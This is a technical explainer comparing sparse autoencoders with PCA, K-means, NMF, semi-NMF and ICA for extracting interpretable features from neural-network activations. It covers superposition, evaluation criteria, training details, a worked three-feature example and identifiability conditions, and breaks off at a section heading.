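# Sparse autoencoders compared with PCA, K-means and NMF for finding interpretable features

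## Activations, features and dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), principal component analysis (PCA), K-means clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are methods for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts that people may be able to interpret. Each method takes a large collection of the vectors that a network computes between input and output, and returns a set of directions in the space of those vectors. Researchers then check whether the inputs on which a direction is strongly present have something in common, such as French text or dogs' ears. PCA, K-means and NMF are decades old. SAEs became the standard tool for language models from 2023 onward, and researchers still dispute whether their directions are better than those of the older methods, and in what sense. The comparison also includes two related methods, independent component analysis (ICA)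 and semi-NMF, because some of the closest results involve them.

### Neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Many image models do the same for small patches of a picture. The length of an activation, or its dimension, depends on the network's design. It is 768 in GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, and several thousand in large models. In some layers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and researchers call the individual numbers in those layers neurons.

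The simplest way to interpret an activation is one neuron at a time, and this sometimes works. In the image classifier InceptionV1, many early neurons clearly match one visual feature, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A label for such a neuron would have to list everything it responds to, with no way to tell whether the list was complete.

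Researchers therefore look for directions in the whole space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction. On this view, an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. An early hint of this came from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

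The definition of a feature is less settled than the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively preferred the third. The choice affects what counts as a good result, because human raters can judge whether a property is understandable but not whether a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it.

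### The superposition hypothesis

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because when one feature is present, the readings change slightly for other features whose directions aren't exactly perpendicular to it. The interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

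Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network. They trained it to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

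An even smaller case shows why this can work. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on-or-off features in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A value of 1 means the first feature is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on average once in 400 inputs, and a ReLU readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

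It is still unclear whether large networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy models, and four years later Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can also arise without it. If two features each have their own neuron and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons for every feature. The success of SAEs doesn't settle the question either, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.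 Much of the theoretical advantage of SAEs depends on superposition being common, since a method that can return only d directions would then have to miss features.

### One template for all the methods

The methods have more in common than their names suggest. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, write K-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs as versions of one problem. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per dimension. Then look for two smaller or sparser matrices whose product comes close to it:

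A ≈ ZD

D is the dictionary, and each of its rows is a component, or direction. Each row of Z is a code, which lists the weight of each component in one activation. Fitting minimizes the sum of squared differences between A and ZD.

The data and the squared error alone do not determine a single set of directions, because multiplying D by an invertible matrix and Z by its inverse changes the components but leaves the product the same. The directions also depend on the constraints placed on Z and D, which differ between methods.

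| Method | Constraint on the codes Z | Constraint on the dictionary D |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | none on sign or sparsity | components perpendicular and of unit length |
| K-means | a single 1 per activation, otherwise 0 | none; each component ends up as the centre of a cluster |
| NMF | no negative values | no negative values |
| Semi-NMF | no negative values | none on sign |
| ICA | weights as independent of one another as possible | in the standard form, no more components than dimensions |
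| SAE | few non-zero values, normally none negative, computed by a trained encoder | none on sign; usually more components than dimensions |

Semi-NMF suits neural networks because activations often contain negative numbers. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to neurons in language models, using components that can contain negative numbers but combine only by addition. An SAE component, together with the value the encoder gives it, is called a latent.

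Four quantities describe the outcome, and one example can illustrate all four. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) decomposed 64-number vectors that a model computes for ten-metre squares of the Earth's surface.

- Width is the number of components in the dictionary. Their main SAEs had a width of 1,024.
- A dictionary is overcomplete if its width exceeds the dimension of the activations. With 1,024 components for 64 dimensions, theirs was overcomplete by a factor of 16.
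- L0 is the average number of non-zero weights in a code. It was about 16, so a typical square used 1.6% of the dictionary.
- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces: one minus the summed squared error, divided by the summed squared distance of the activations from their mean. If the error is a tenth of that distance, explained variance is 90%. At equal L0 the SAEs reproduced the vectors better than PCA did, and they left about an eighth as much variation unexplained as an SAE whose dictionary was random and never trained.

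Overcompleteness makes sparser codes possible. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, but also twice the third. Both codes are exact, and a sparsity constraint favours the one with a single non-zero weight.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so each dictionary could miss up to 35% of it.

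### From image patches to language models

The idea of a sparse, overcomplete dictionary came from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996) decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns, which resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. By then, as Barez and colleagues recount, Elman (1991) had applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed with each word of a sentence. Later work on image models used K-means and NMF. The ACE technique grouped activations into visual concepts with K-means, and CRAFT factorised them with NMF.

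Researchers then turned to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Yun and colleagues (2021) factorised the hidden states of the language model BERT into a signed dictionary with non-negative codes, which is close to semi-NMF. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a single-layer transformer, other groups did the same on small language models, and within a year Templeton and colleagues had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet. Much of the appeal of SAEs was that they scale, since they train like any other neural network, on graphics processors and with as much data as the available computing power allows. Researchers have recently returned to the older methods as well. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that ICA had been underestimated for language models.

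### Six meanings of "good features"

Papers that call one method better than another may be measuring quite different things. The evidence falls under six headings.

- Reconstruction: how much of the activations the dictionary reproduces at a given L0.
- Interpretability to people: whether someone can describe what a component responds to, well enough to predict where it will be active in new data. A language model now often stands in for the person, and the result is an auto-interpretation score.
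- Stability: whether a second run, with another random seed or data sample, returns the same dictionary. Fel and colleagues pair off the components of two dictionaries as favourably as possible and average the cosine similarity of the pairs; identical dictionaries score 1.
- Usefulness for prediction: whether a classifier that sees only a few components can detect a labelled concept.
- Causal effect: whether deleting a component, or adding more of it, changes the network's output in the expected way.
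- Match to what the network really uses: whether the components are the units in which the network computes.

The last is what most people hope for and the hardest to test, since nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model. Some researchers approach it through artificial data with known features. Another way is to require that a feature-based explanation predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to, which Shi and colleagues do at the top of a six-level scale of claims.

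Success on one criterion implies little about success on the others. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) decomposes vectors that summarise online shoppers' purchases. ICA left 8% of the variance unexplained, while a form of K-means left 39%. But the two methods did almost equally well at finding shoppers who fitted a description such as "gardener". The top of the ranking held 1.86 times as many correct users as expected by chance for ICA, and 1.85 times as many for K-means.

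A direction can matter a great deal for reconstruction but have little causal effect. Shi and colleagues report a result from Braun and colleagues (2024) about the highest-variance direction at one place in a language model. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for that direction, although scrambling it had no functional effect beyond the first token. An SAE trained to take the model's output into account used two. Even a correct direction may be useless for control. In a toy setting with known features, Bal (2026) examined 22 features that an SAE had matched with a cosine similarity above 0.90. For 2 of them, the corresponding latent never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the number rose to as many as 17.

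### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A wider dictionary, meaning one with more components, is more likely to contain a component that lines up with a given concept by chance, and many tests count only the best match. In an experiment with 75 known types of shopper, Kozaczuk and colleagues gave their SAE 300 components and every classical method 75 or fewer. When they widened K-means to 512 components, it found more of the true directions than the SAE did in vectors of up to 48 dimensions, but its codes did not come closer to the true mixture of types in each shopper. The same check is impossible for PCA and standard ICA, which cannot have more components than the vectors have dimensions.

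Explained variance can't be interpreted without L0, since PCA with all 64 components reproduces a vector of 64 numbers perfectly just by changing the coordinates. Benson and colleagues therefore allowed PCA, ICA and NMF only as many components as the SAE used on average. This limit restricts PCA more than the SAE because the two still differ in width. PCA uses the same 16 components for every input, while the SAE selects about 16 out of 1,024 for each input. Matching L0 can also mean altering a method. The "K-means" of Kozaczuk and colleagues replaces the single 1 in each code with similarities to several cluster centres, cut off so that L0 equals the SAE's target.

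The amount of training data often differs between methods by orders of magnitude. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer and compared it with public SAEs, some of which were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gave PCA and ICA the same amount of data as the SAEs. Equal data is right for comparing what each method can extract from a given sample, but less clearly right for comparing the methods at their best, since an SAE has many more parameters to fit.

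Negative values cause different problems for different methods. NMF cannot accept them, so Kozaczuk and colleagues shifted their data to make every value non-negative. Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of preprocessing may distort the structure of the space. PCA and ICA produce signed weights, so a component may represent one thing when its weight is positive and another when it is negative. Liu and Han split each ICA component into two non-negative halves to make it comparable to an SAE latent. SAEs cannot assign negative weights. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) applied them to differences between activations, where some true weights are negative. The SAE set those weights to zero and sometimes raised unrelated latents instead.

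Tuning is the hardest condition to verify, because papers rarely record how long anyone spent on a baseline. For example, an influential early comparison with SAEs ran ICA with off-the-shelf code, which Liu and Han found unreliable on language models. On GPT-2 Small, a plain fit to a million activations converged on 2 of 12 layers. After they scaled all activations to equal length and accepted fits in which at least 95% of the components had converged, 10 layers passed. A poor score for ICA in older work may therefore be due more to the software than to the method.

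## How each method decomposes activations

Besides their constraints on the codes Z and the dictionary D, the methods differ in how they search for these matrices and how they encode an activation outside the data used for fitting. The second difference matters because researchers usually fit a dictionary on one sample and then apply it to others.

### A small example

To compare the methods on known features, suppose a network represents three features in two-dimensional activations. Having more features than dimensions is called superposition. The feature directions point at 0°, 120° and 240°, or (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in coordinates. Each data point contains exactly one feature, at strength 1 or 2 with equal probability, so there are six possible points, two on each of three rays from the origin.

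The three directions add up to zero, so the mean of the data is the origin. The average squared strength is 2.5, and it divides evenly between the two dimensions. The variance is therefore 1.25 along an axis at any angle.

### PCA

PCA can compute its perpendicular components directly, without any search:

1. Subtract the mean activation from every row of A.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together.
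3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the data along it.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the dictionary.

PCA codes a new activation x by subtracting the mean m and taking the dot product with each component: z = (x − m)Dᵀ. No other k directions give a lower squared reconstruction error. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) therefore describes PCA as an optimal linear autoencoder, a pair of linear maps that compress the data and then reconstruct it. An SAE has the same two parts, with a nonlinear step between them and usually a much wider middle layer.

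PCA's codes are dense, meaning that almost every component has some weight in almost every activation. PCA also ignores whatever does not vary. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dog pictures that all show the dog's head. The head may be essential to how the network recognises a dog, but its contribution is in the mean, which PCA subtracts in step 1.

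In the three-feature example, the variance is equal in all directions, so PCA has no preferred axes. With a finite sample, the pair of axes it returns depends on chance fluctuations in the data. Each component explains half the variance, so two reconstruct the data perfectly. However, the components are 90° apart and the features are 120° apart, so at most one component can lie along a feature, and PCA misses at least two of the three.

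### K-means and K-means encoding

K-means allows only a single 1 in each code, so it approximates each activation by one component. The standard algorithm reduces the squared error by alternating between two steps:

1. Choose k starting points, called centroids.
2. Assign every activation to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

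Neither step of K-means can increase the error, but the result depends on the starting centroids, so people usually run the algorithm several times and keep the solution with the lowest error. A new activation gets a 1 for its nearest centroid and a 0 for every other centroid.

With three clusters, the best solution for the example puts one centroid on each ray at strength 1.5, halfway between the two points there. Every point is then 0.5 away from its centroid, so the average squared error is 0.25. The total variance is 2.5, so K-means explains 90% of it. K-means finds all three directions but loses the strengths, because it represents the weak and strong points on a ray with the same single 1. Six clusters would remove the error entirely but would use two components for each feature, one for each strength.

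A bigger limitation is that a code with a single 1 can't describe an activation that contains several features. K-means encoding, the variant that Kozaczuk and colleagues adapted from Coates and Ng (2012), changes only the codes, not the clustering. It computes the cosine similarity between an activation and every centroid, then zeroes negative values and any values below the threshold that gives the target L0.

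In the example, K-means encoding gives a point at 0° a similarity of 1 to its own centroid and −0.5 to the other two, so the code is (1, 0, 0). Cosine similarity ignores length, so the code is the same at strength 1 and strength 2. This did no harm in the synthetic test of Kozaczuk and colleagues, where all vectors had the same length. Using cosine similarity also means that the similarities are not weights for rebuilding the activation, so Kozaczuk and colleagues had to fit a separate linear map from codes back to activations to measure how much variance the codes preserve.

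### NMF and semi-NMF

Because NMF allows no negative values, its components can only add to one another and never cancel, which tends to produce parts, such as eyes or wheels. The classical algorithm starts from random positive numbers and rescales them:

1. Multiply each entry of Z by the matching entry of ADᵀ, divided by that of ZDDᵀ.
2. Multiply each entry of D by the matching entry of ZᵀA, divided by that of ZᵀZD.
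3. Repeat until the error stops falling.

NMF requires all factors to be non-negative, so entries can shrink towards zero but not go below it. To encode a new activation, NMF keeps the dictionary D fixed and solves a small optimisation problem to find the non-negative weights with the least squared error. Fel and colleagues describe the resulting codes as sparser than the dense codes of PCA but less sparse than those of K-means, which contain a single 1. This moderate sparsity is a side effect, since the objective has no term that encourages zeros.

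Plain NMF can't be applied to the example because four of the six points have a negative first coordinate. One remedy is to add 1 to every first coordinate and 1.73 to every second, which makes all entries non-negative. But this moves the point at 240° and strength 2 to (0, 0), which is naturally encoded as all zeros, as if no feature were present, even though the third feature is at full strength.

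Splitting each coordinate into two, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, works better here. For example, (−0.5, 0.87) becomes (0, 0.5, 0.87, 0). In these four dimensions, NMF with three components recovers the three features exactly. But the split components no longer add up correctly when features with opposite signs in a coordinate combine. If one feature contributes +1 to a coordinate and another −0.5, the activation contains their sum, 0.5, which splits into (0.5, 0), while adding the split components gives (1, 0.5).

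Semi-NMF removes the problem by constraining only the codes. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* fits it by alternating between two updates:

1. With the codes fixed, solve for the best D directly, as in ordinary linear regression.
2. With D fixed, rescale the codes by positive factors, as in NMF.

The method then makes each component sparse by keeping only the neurons with the largest weights and setting the others to zero, so that the component becomes a small group of neurons. To test components on new sentences, the paper measures their cosine similarity to each token's activation instead of solving for new codes.

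Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, put the sparsity in the codes instead. They studied models that write captions for pictures. For a word such as "dog", they collected the activations behind that word across many images and decomposed them into 20 components. Their objective is

‖A − ZD‖² + λ‖Z‖₁, with Z ≥ 0 and no component longer than 1.

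‖Z‖₁ is the sum of all the weights, and λ sets how strongly the fit penalises them. The code for a new activation minimises the same objective with D fixed.

Without the penalty, semi-NMF can reproduce all six points in the example with components along the true features, but components at 30°, 150° and 270° work equally well because their non-negative combinations also reach every point in the plane. The weights aren't unique either, because the three true directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three weights doesn't change the reconstruction. A small penalty resolves both problems, since the sum of the weights is smallest only when each point uses one component pointing straight at it.

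### ICA

ICA makes its weights as independent as possible, in practice by searching for weights whose distribution doesn't look like a Gaussian bell curve. This works because a mixture of many independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the individual quantities usually do. Liu and Han give a related reason to expect this to help with language models. A direction that matters only for certain tokens has values that are near zero most of the time and occasionally large, which is far from a bell curve.

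The most common algorithm, FastICA, has three stages:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean.
2. Whiten the data, which means rotating and rescaling it so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The matrix for this step, K, comes from the same calculation as PCA.
3. Find a rotation W that makes the coordinates of the whitened data as non-Gaussian as possible.

In the third stage, FastICA replaces each row w of W with the average of y·tanh(w·y) over the whitened activations y, minus w times the average of 1 − tanh²(w·y). It then makes the rows perpendicular again and repeats both steps until the rows stop changing. This can take a long time on language-model activations and sometimes fails to converge.

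ICA encodes a new activation by centring it and multiplying it by a single matrix, R = WK. The resulting weights can be positive or negative, and usually none are exactly zero, so comparisons that require sparse codes, such as that of Kozaczuk and colleagues, set small weights to zero. Each component has separate directions for reading and writing, whereas in PCA the two are identical. Liu and Han use the rows of R to measure how strongly a component is present. To change an activation or compare a component with an SAE feature, they use the pseudoinverse of R, which converts weights back into activations.

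Standard ICA can return at most two components for two-dimensional data, so it can't find all three features. In this example, it also has little basis for choosing which two to return. Whitening only rescales the data, because the variance is already equal in all directions. Kurtosis, a classical measure of non-Gaussianity, is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. Here it is 2.04 in every direction, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so the data is clearly non-Gaussian, but kurtosis can't be used to choose between directions.

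### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns a dictionary together with a function that computes the codes. In the basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU((x − b)W + c)

x̂ = zD + b

Here x is the activation, z its code and x̂ the reconstruction. W has one column for each latent, D has one row for each latent, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises

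‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second, the L1 penalty, rewards small weights. The natural penalty would be the number of non-zero weights, but a small change in the parameters almost never changes that number, so unlike the L1 penalty, it provides no gradient for training.

An SAE could also reduce the penalty on its weights without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the weights and doubling the length of its decoder directions. The usual remedy is to keep each decoder direction at length 1. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes an alternative, which multiplies each weight in the penalty by the length of its direction.

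Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe training in detail for a public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 language models. In outline:

1. Run the language model over a large body of text, store its activations, shuffle them and scale them to a standard size.
2. Start the decoder from random directions of length 1, and the encoder from the transpose of the decoder.
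3. Take a batch of 4,096 activations and compute the codes, the reconstructions and the loss.
4. Adjust all parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and rescale the decoder directions to length 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, raising the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

With 8 billion activations, this comes to nearly two million steps. Some latents stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues, who count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, found up to 90% dead latents when they did nothing to prevent it. Their two main remedies were to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With both, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

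An SAE with three latents can reconstruct the three-feature data exactly. It does so when the decoder directions are the true features, the encoder uses the same directions (tied weights) and both offsets are zero. A point at 0° and strength 2 has dot products of 2, −1 and −1 with the three directions. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. The same happens for points on the other two rays.

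An SAE with four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of the two axes, also reconstructs every point exactly. But it needs two latents for most points and its weights have a larger sum, so the L1 penalty favours the solution with the true features.

The L1 penalty also has a cost, known as shrinkage. It always pays to make a weight slightly too small, because the first bit of error costs less than the penalty saves. In the example with λ = 0.2, the best SAE reports strengths of 0.9 and 1.9 instead of 1 and 2. Three newer variants avoid the L1 penalty:

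- TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the n × k largest values in a whole batch of n activations, and replaces this rule after training with one fixed threshold for all latents.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

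TopK makes L0 easy to control but uses the same number of latents for every token. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens, and Bussmann and colleagues found some tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80.

JumpReLU can penalise the number of active latents directly. Moving a threshold slightly has no effect on most activations, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is normally zero. But the loss averaged over all the data changes smoothly with the threshold, because some activations always lie close to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

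### Encoding and solving for a code

SAEs differ from older dictionary methods mainly in their encoder. The classical approach, sparse coding, runs a separate search for each activation. Given the dictionary, it looks for the code with at most k non-zero weights that gives the smallest error. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that solving this exactly is generally intractable, so people use approximations such as orthogonal matching pursuit. That method picks the component most aligned with the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, recomputing all the weights after each choice. To learn the dictionary as well, algorithms such as K-SVD alternate between solving for the codes and updating the components.

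An SAE replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that the SAE learns a general rule once and applies it to every activation. The rule may not return the best code, and this shortfall is called the amortisation gap.

Suppose the features at 0° and 120° in this example are both present at strength 1. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which has a dot product of 0.5 with each of their directions and −1 with the third. The encoder was exact for single features, but it now returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0) because each feature partly cancels the other's activation. The reconstruction has the right direction but only half the right length. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.6 would leave single features unchanged but set both activations to zero here.

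Matching pursuit, restricted to positive weights, handles the new point correctly. It first picks one of the two features at weight 0.5, then finds the other in the remainder, and the final recalculation sets both weights to 1. Without this restriction, the sparsest code would be −1 for the third feature, which omits both features that are actually present, because the new point is exactly opposite the third direction. Nelson and colleagues' formulation of sparse coding allows negative weights.

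The other methods can be applied to the new point as well, with the dictionaries they learned from single features:

| Method | Weights for the features at 0°, 120°, 240° | Squared error (squared length of the point: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0 (a tie) | 1.75 |
| K-means encoding | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | does not reconstruct directly |
| NMF on split coordinates | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 0.19 |
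| SAE with tied weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| Semi-NMF with a very small L1 penalty | 1, 1, 0 | close to 0 |

PCA and ICA reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, including this one, but they assign weights to two axes rather than to the three features.

Giving the SAE separate encoder weights is enough for this particular pair, but no weights work for all three pairs at once. To report a single feature correctly at strengths 1 and 2, a latent's encoder weights must have a dot product of 1 with that feature's direction, and its offset must be zero. To ignore the other two features when they appear alongside it, the weights must have a dot product of 0 with each of their directions. These dot products add up to 1, but they would have to add up to 0 because the three directions do. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves a general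 version of this: an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity always has an amortisation gap.

The theorem doesn't show that the gap is large. Real activations have many more dimensions than this example, so feature directions overlap far less, but many more features are also active at once. If 100 other features of equal strength are active, and each overlaps a given feature by about 0.05 with random sign, their combined interference is typically about half that feature's strength. A trained encoder can compensate for part of this interference.

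### Data, memory and computing cost

PCA is the least computationally demanding method. It needs one pass through the data and stores only a covariance matrix, so the amount of data hardly affects memory use. For GPT-2 Small, this matrix has 768 × 768 entries, or about 600,000. ICA starts with the same calculation but then goes through the data repeatedly. Liu and Han's most successful procedure took 2,741 iterations for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, about 230 per layer, each over the same million activations.

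The widest SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small had 24,576 latents and about 38 million encoder and decoder weights. Training one on a billion tokens, as they did, takes by a rough count several hundred times as much arithmetic as the ICA fit and produces 32 times as many components.

K-means and NMF don't have PCA's limit on width, but both become harder to fit as width grows, for different reasons. In K-means, every pass compares each activation with each centroid, so the computation grows in proportion to the width. Each centroid also has less data to determine its position, because each activation helps position only one centroid, whereas in an SAE with an L0 of 50, each activation contributes to 50 latents.

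In the form described above, NMF and semi-NMF store a weight for every combination of activation and component. For a million activations and 16,384 components, that takes about 65 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the storage grows in proportion to the number of activations. Published applications to neural networks have mostly been small. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* used 100 to 400 components, and Parekh and colleagues used 20 for each word. K-SVD and similar methods solve a separate problem for every activation in every round, and according to Nelson and colleagues they do not scale to the millions or billions of tokens that SAEs use.

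SAEs don't need to store codes because the encoder can recompute them. Training uses one batch at a time, so memory use doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

| Method | Largest possible width | Main work in fitting | Work to code a new activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | dimension of the activations | one pass, then eigenvectors | one matrix multiplication |
| ICA (standard) | dimension of the activations | as for PCA, then many passes to find a rotation | one matrix multiplication |
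| K-means | number of data points | many passes comparing activations with centroids | comparison with every centroid |
| NMF and semi-NMF | no fixed limit | repeated updates of all codes and components | a small optimisation problem |
| SAE | no fixed limit | gradient descent over a large number of activations | one matrix multiplication and a nonlinear function |

SAEs scale well, but training many of them takes a lot of computing power and storage. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, and the full set exceeds 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes) and used over 20% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Storing the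 activations was still more efficient than running the language models again for every new SAE.

These figures, which Liu and Han cite as a reason to try ICA first, are for a collection of SAEs covering every layer of two models and selected layers of a third. Training a single SAE takes much less compute. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, Lieberum and colleagues could process one batch in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Smaller runs need even less compute. Each SAE in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) took about three hours on four chips, with some 150 million tokens from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1. Later users can also skip training by using public SAEs, but only for the models and layers those SAEs cover.

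Training a very wide dictionary still takes a lot of computation, even with an SAE. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. In their experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for GPT-4. The computation per token also grows in proportion to the width. Making an SAE ten times wider therefore takes about four times as many tokens and at least 40 times as much computation.

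## What mathematics says each method can recover

Suppose a network's d-dimensional activations are sums of m features, x = f₁w₁ + … + fₘwₘ, with directions w and strengths f. A method recovers the features if its best fit to such data has exactly these directions as components. The order and length of the directions don't matter, because the activations can't determine them, and sign doesn't matter either if strengths can be negative. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data determine it in this sense. Shi and colleagues distinguish identifying the directions from recovering the strengths, since a decoder can get the strengths right while the directions remain undetermined.

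### PCA, ICA and NMF

PCA recovers the features under three conditions. The directions must be perpendicular (wᵢ · wⱼ = 0), the strengths must be uncorrelated (Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) = 0), and no two features may have the same variance. The feature directions are then the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. If two features have equal variance, any two perpendicular axes in the plane they span fit equally well.

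Small departures from these conditions can cause large errors. If two uncorrelated features have equal variance and their directions are 85° apart instead of 90°, PCA returns the line halfway between them and the line perpendicular to it, so both components are more than 42° from either feature. If one feature has four times the variance of the other, the errors shrink to about 2° and 7°. PCA might therefore approximate a few dominant features with very different variances. It is unlikely to approximate hundreds of weaker features, which would have similar variances and often be correlated, as French text and mentions of Paris are.

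ICA allows feature directions at any angle and features of equal variance. It requires the strengths to be statistically independent, so that their joint distribution is the product p(f₁)·…·p(fₘ), and at most one of them can be Gaussian. There must also be no more features than dimensions (m ≤ d), and their directions must be linearly independent. If several strengths are Gaussian, rotating them after whitening leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so ICA cannot determine which rotation gives the original features.

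Non-Gaussian strengths are the most plausible of these conditions for real activations, since most features are usually absent. Full independence can't hold for nested features, because every token about a dog is also about an animal. Superposition violates m ≤ d because it involves more features than dimensions.

The usual condition for NMF is separability, which means that each feature appears alone in at least one activation, x = fᵢwᵢ. The non-negative combinations of the features form a cone, and these single-feature activations lie along its edges. Separability alone doesn't guarantee a unique factorisation in plain NMF, because a wider cone may contain the same data. The factorisation is unique if each feature also has a coordinate where only that feature is non-zero. Any other exact factorisation with the same number of components has the form Z′ = ZQ and D′ = Q⁻¹D for some invertible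 matrix Q. Q has no negative entries because of the single-feature activations, and Q⁻¹ has none because of the single-feature coordinates. Only a matrix that reorders and rescales the components has both properties.

Both halves of this condition are doubtful for neural networks. If the coordinates are neurons, requiring a private coordinate for each feature assumes that each feature already has a monosemantic neuron, one that responds only to that feature. Pure activations are probably rare in language models too, because the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues often had hundreds of latents active on a token.

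One alternative is to drop the private coordinates and choose the components from the activations themselves. This can return more components than dimensions, but the codes may be ambiguous. For example, in a cone shaped like a square pyramid, the line through the centre is an equal mixture of either pair of opposite edges. Semi-NMF always needs an extra rule too, such as the L1 penalty in the three-direction example.

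### Sparse dictionaries

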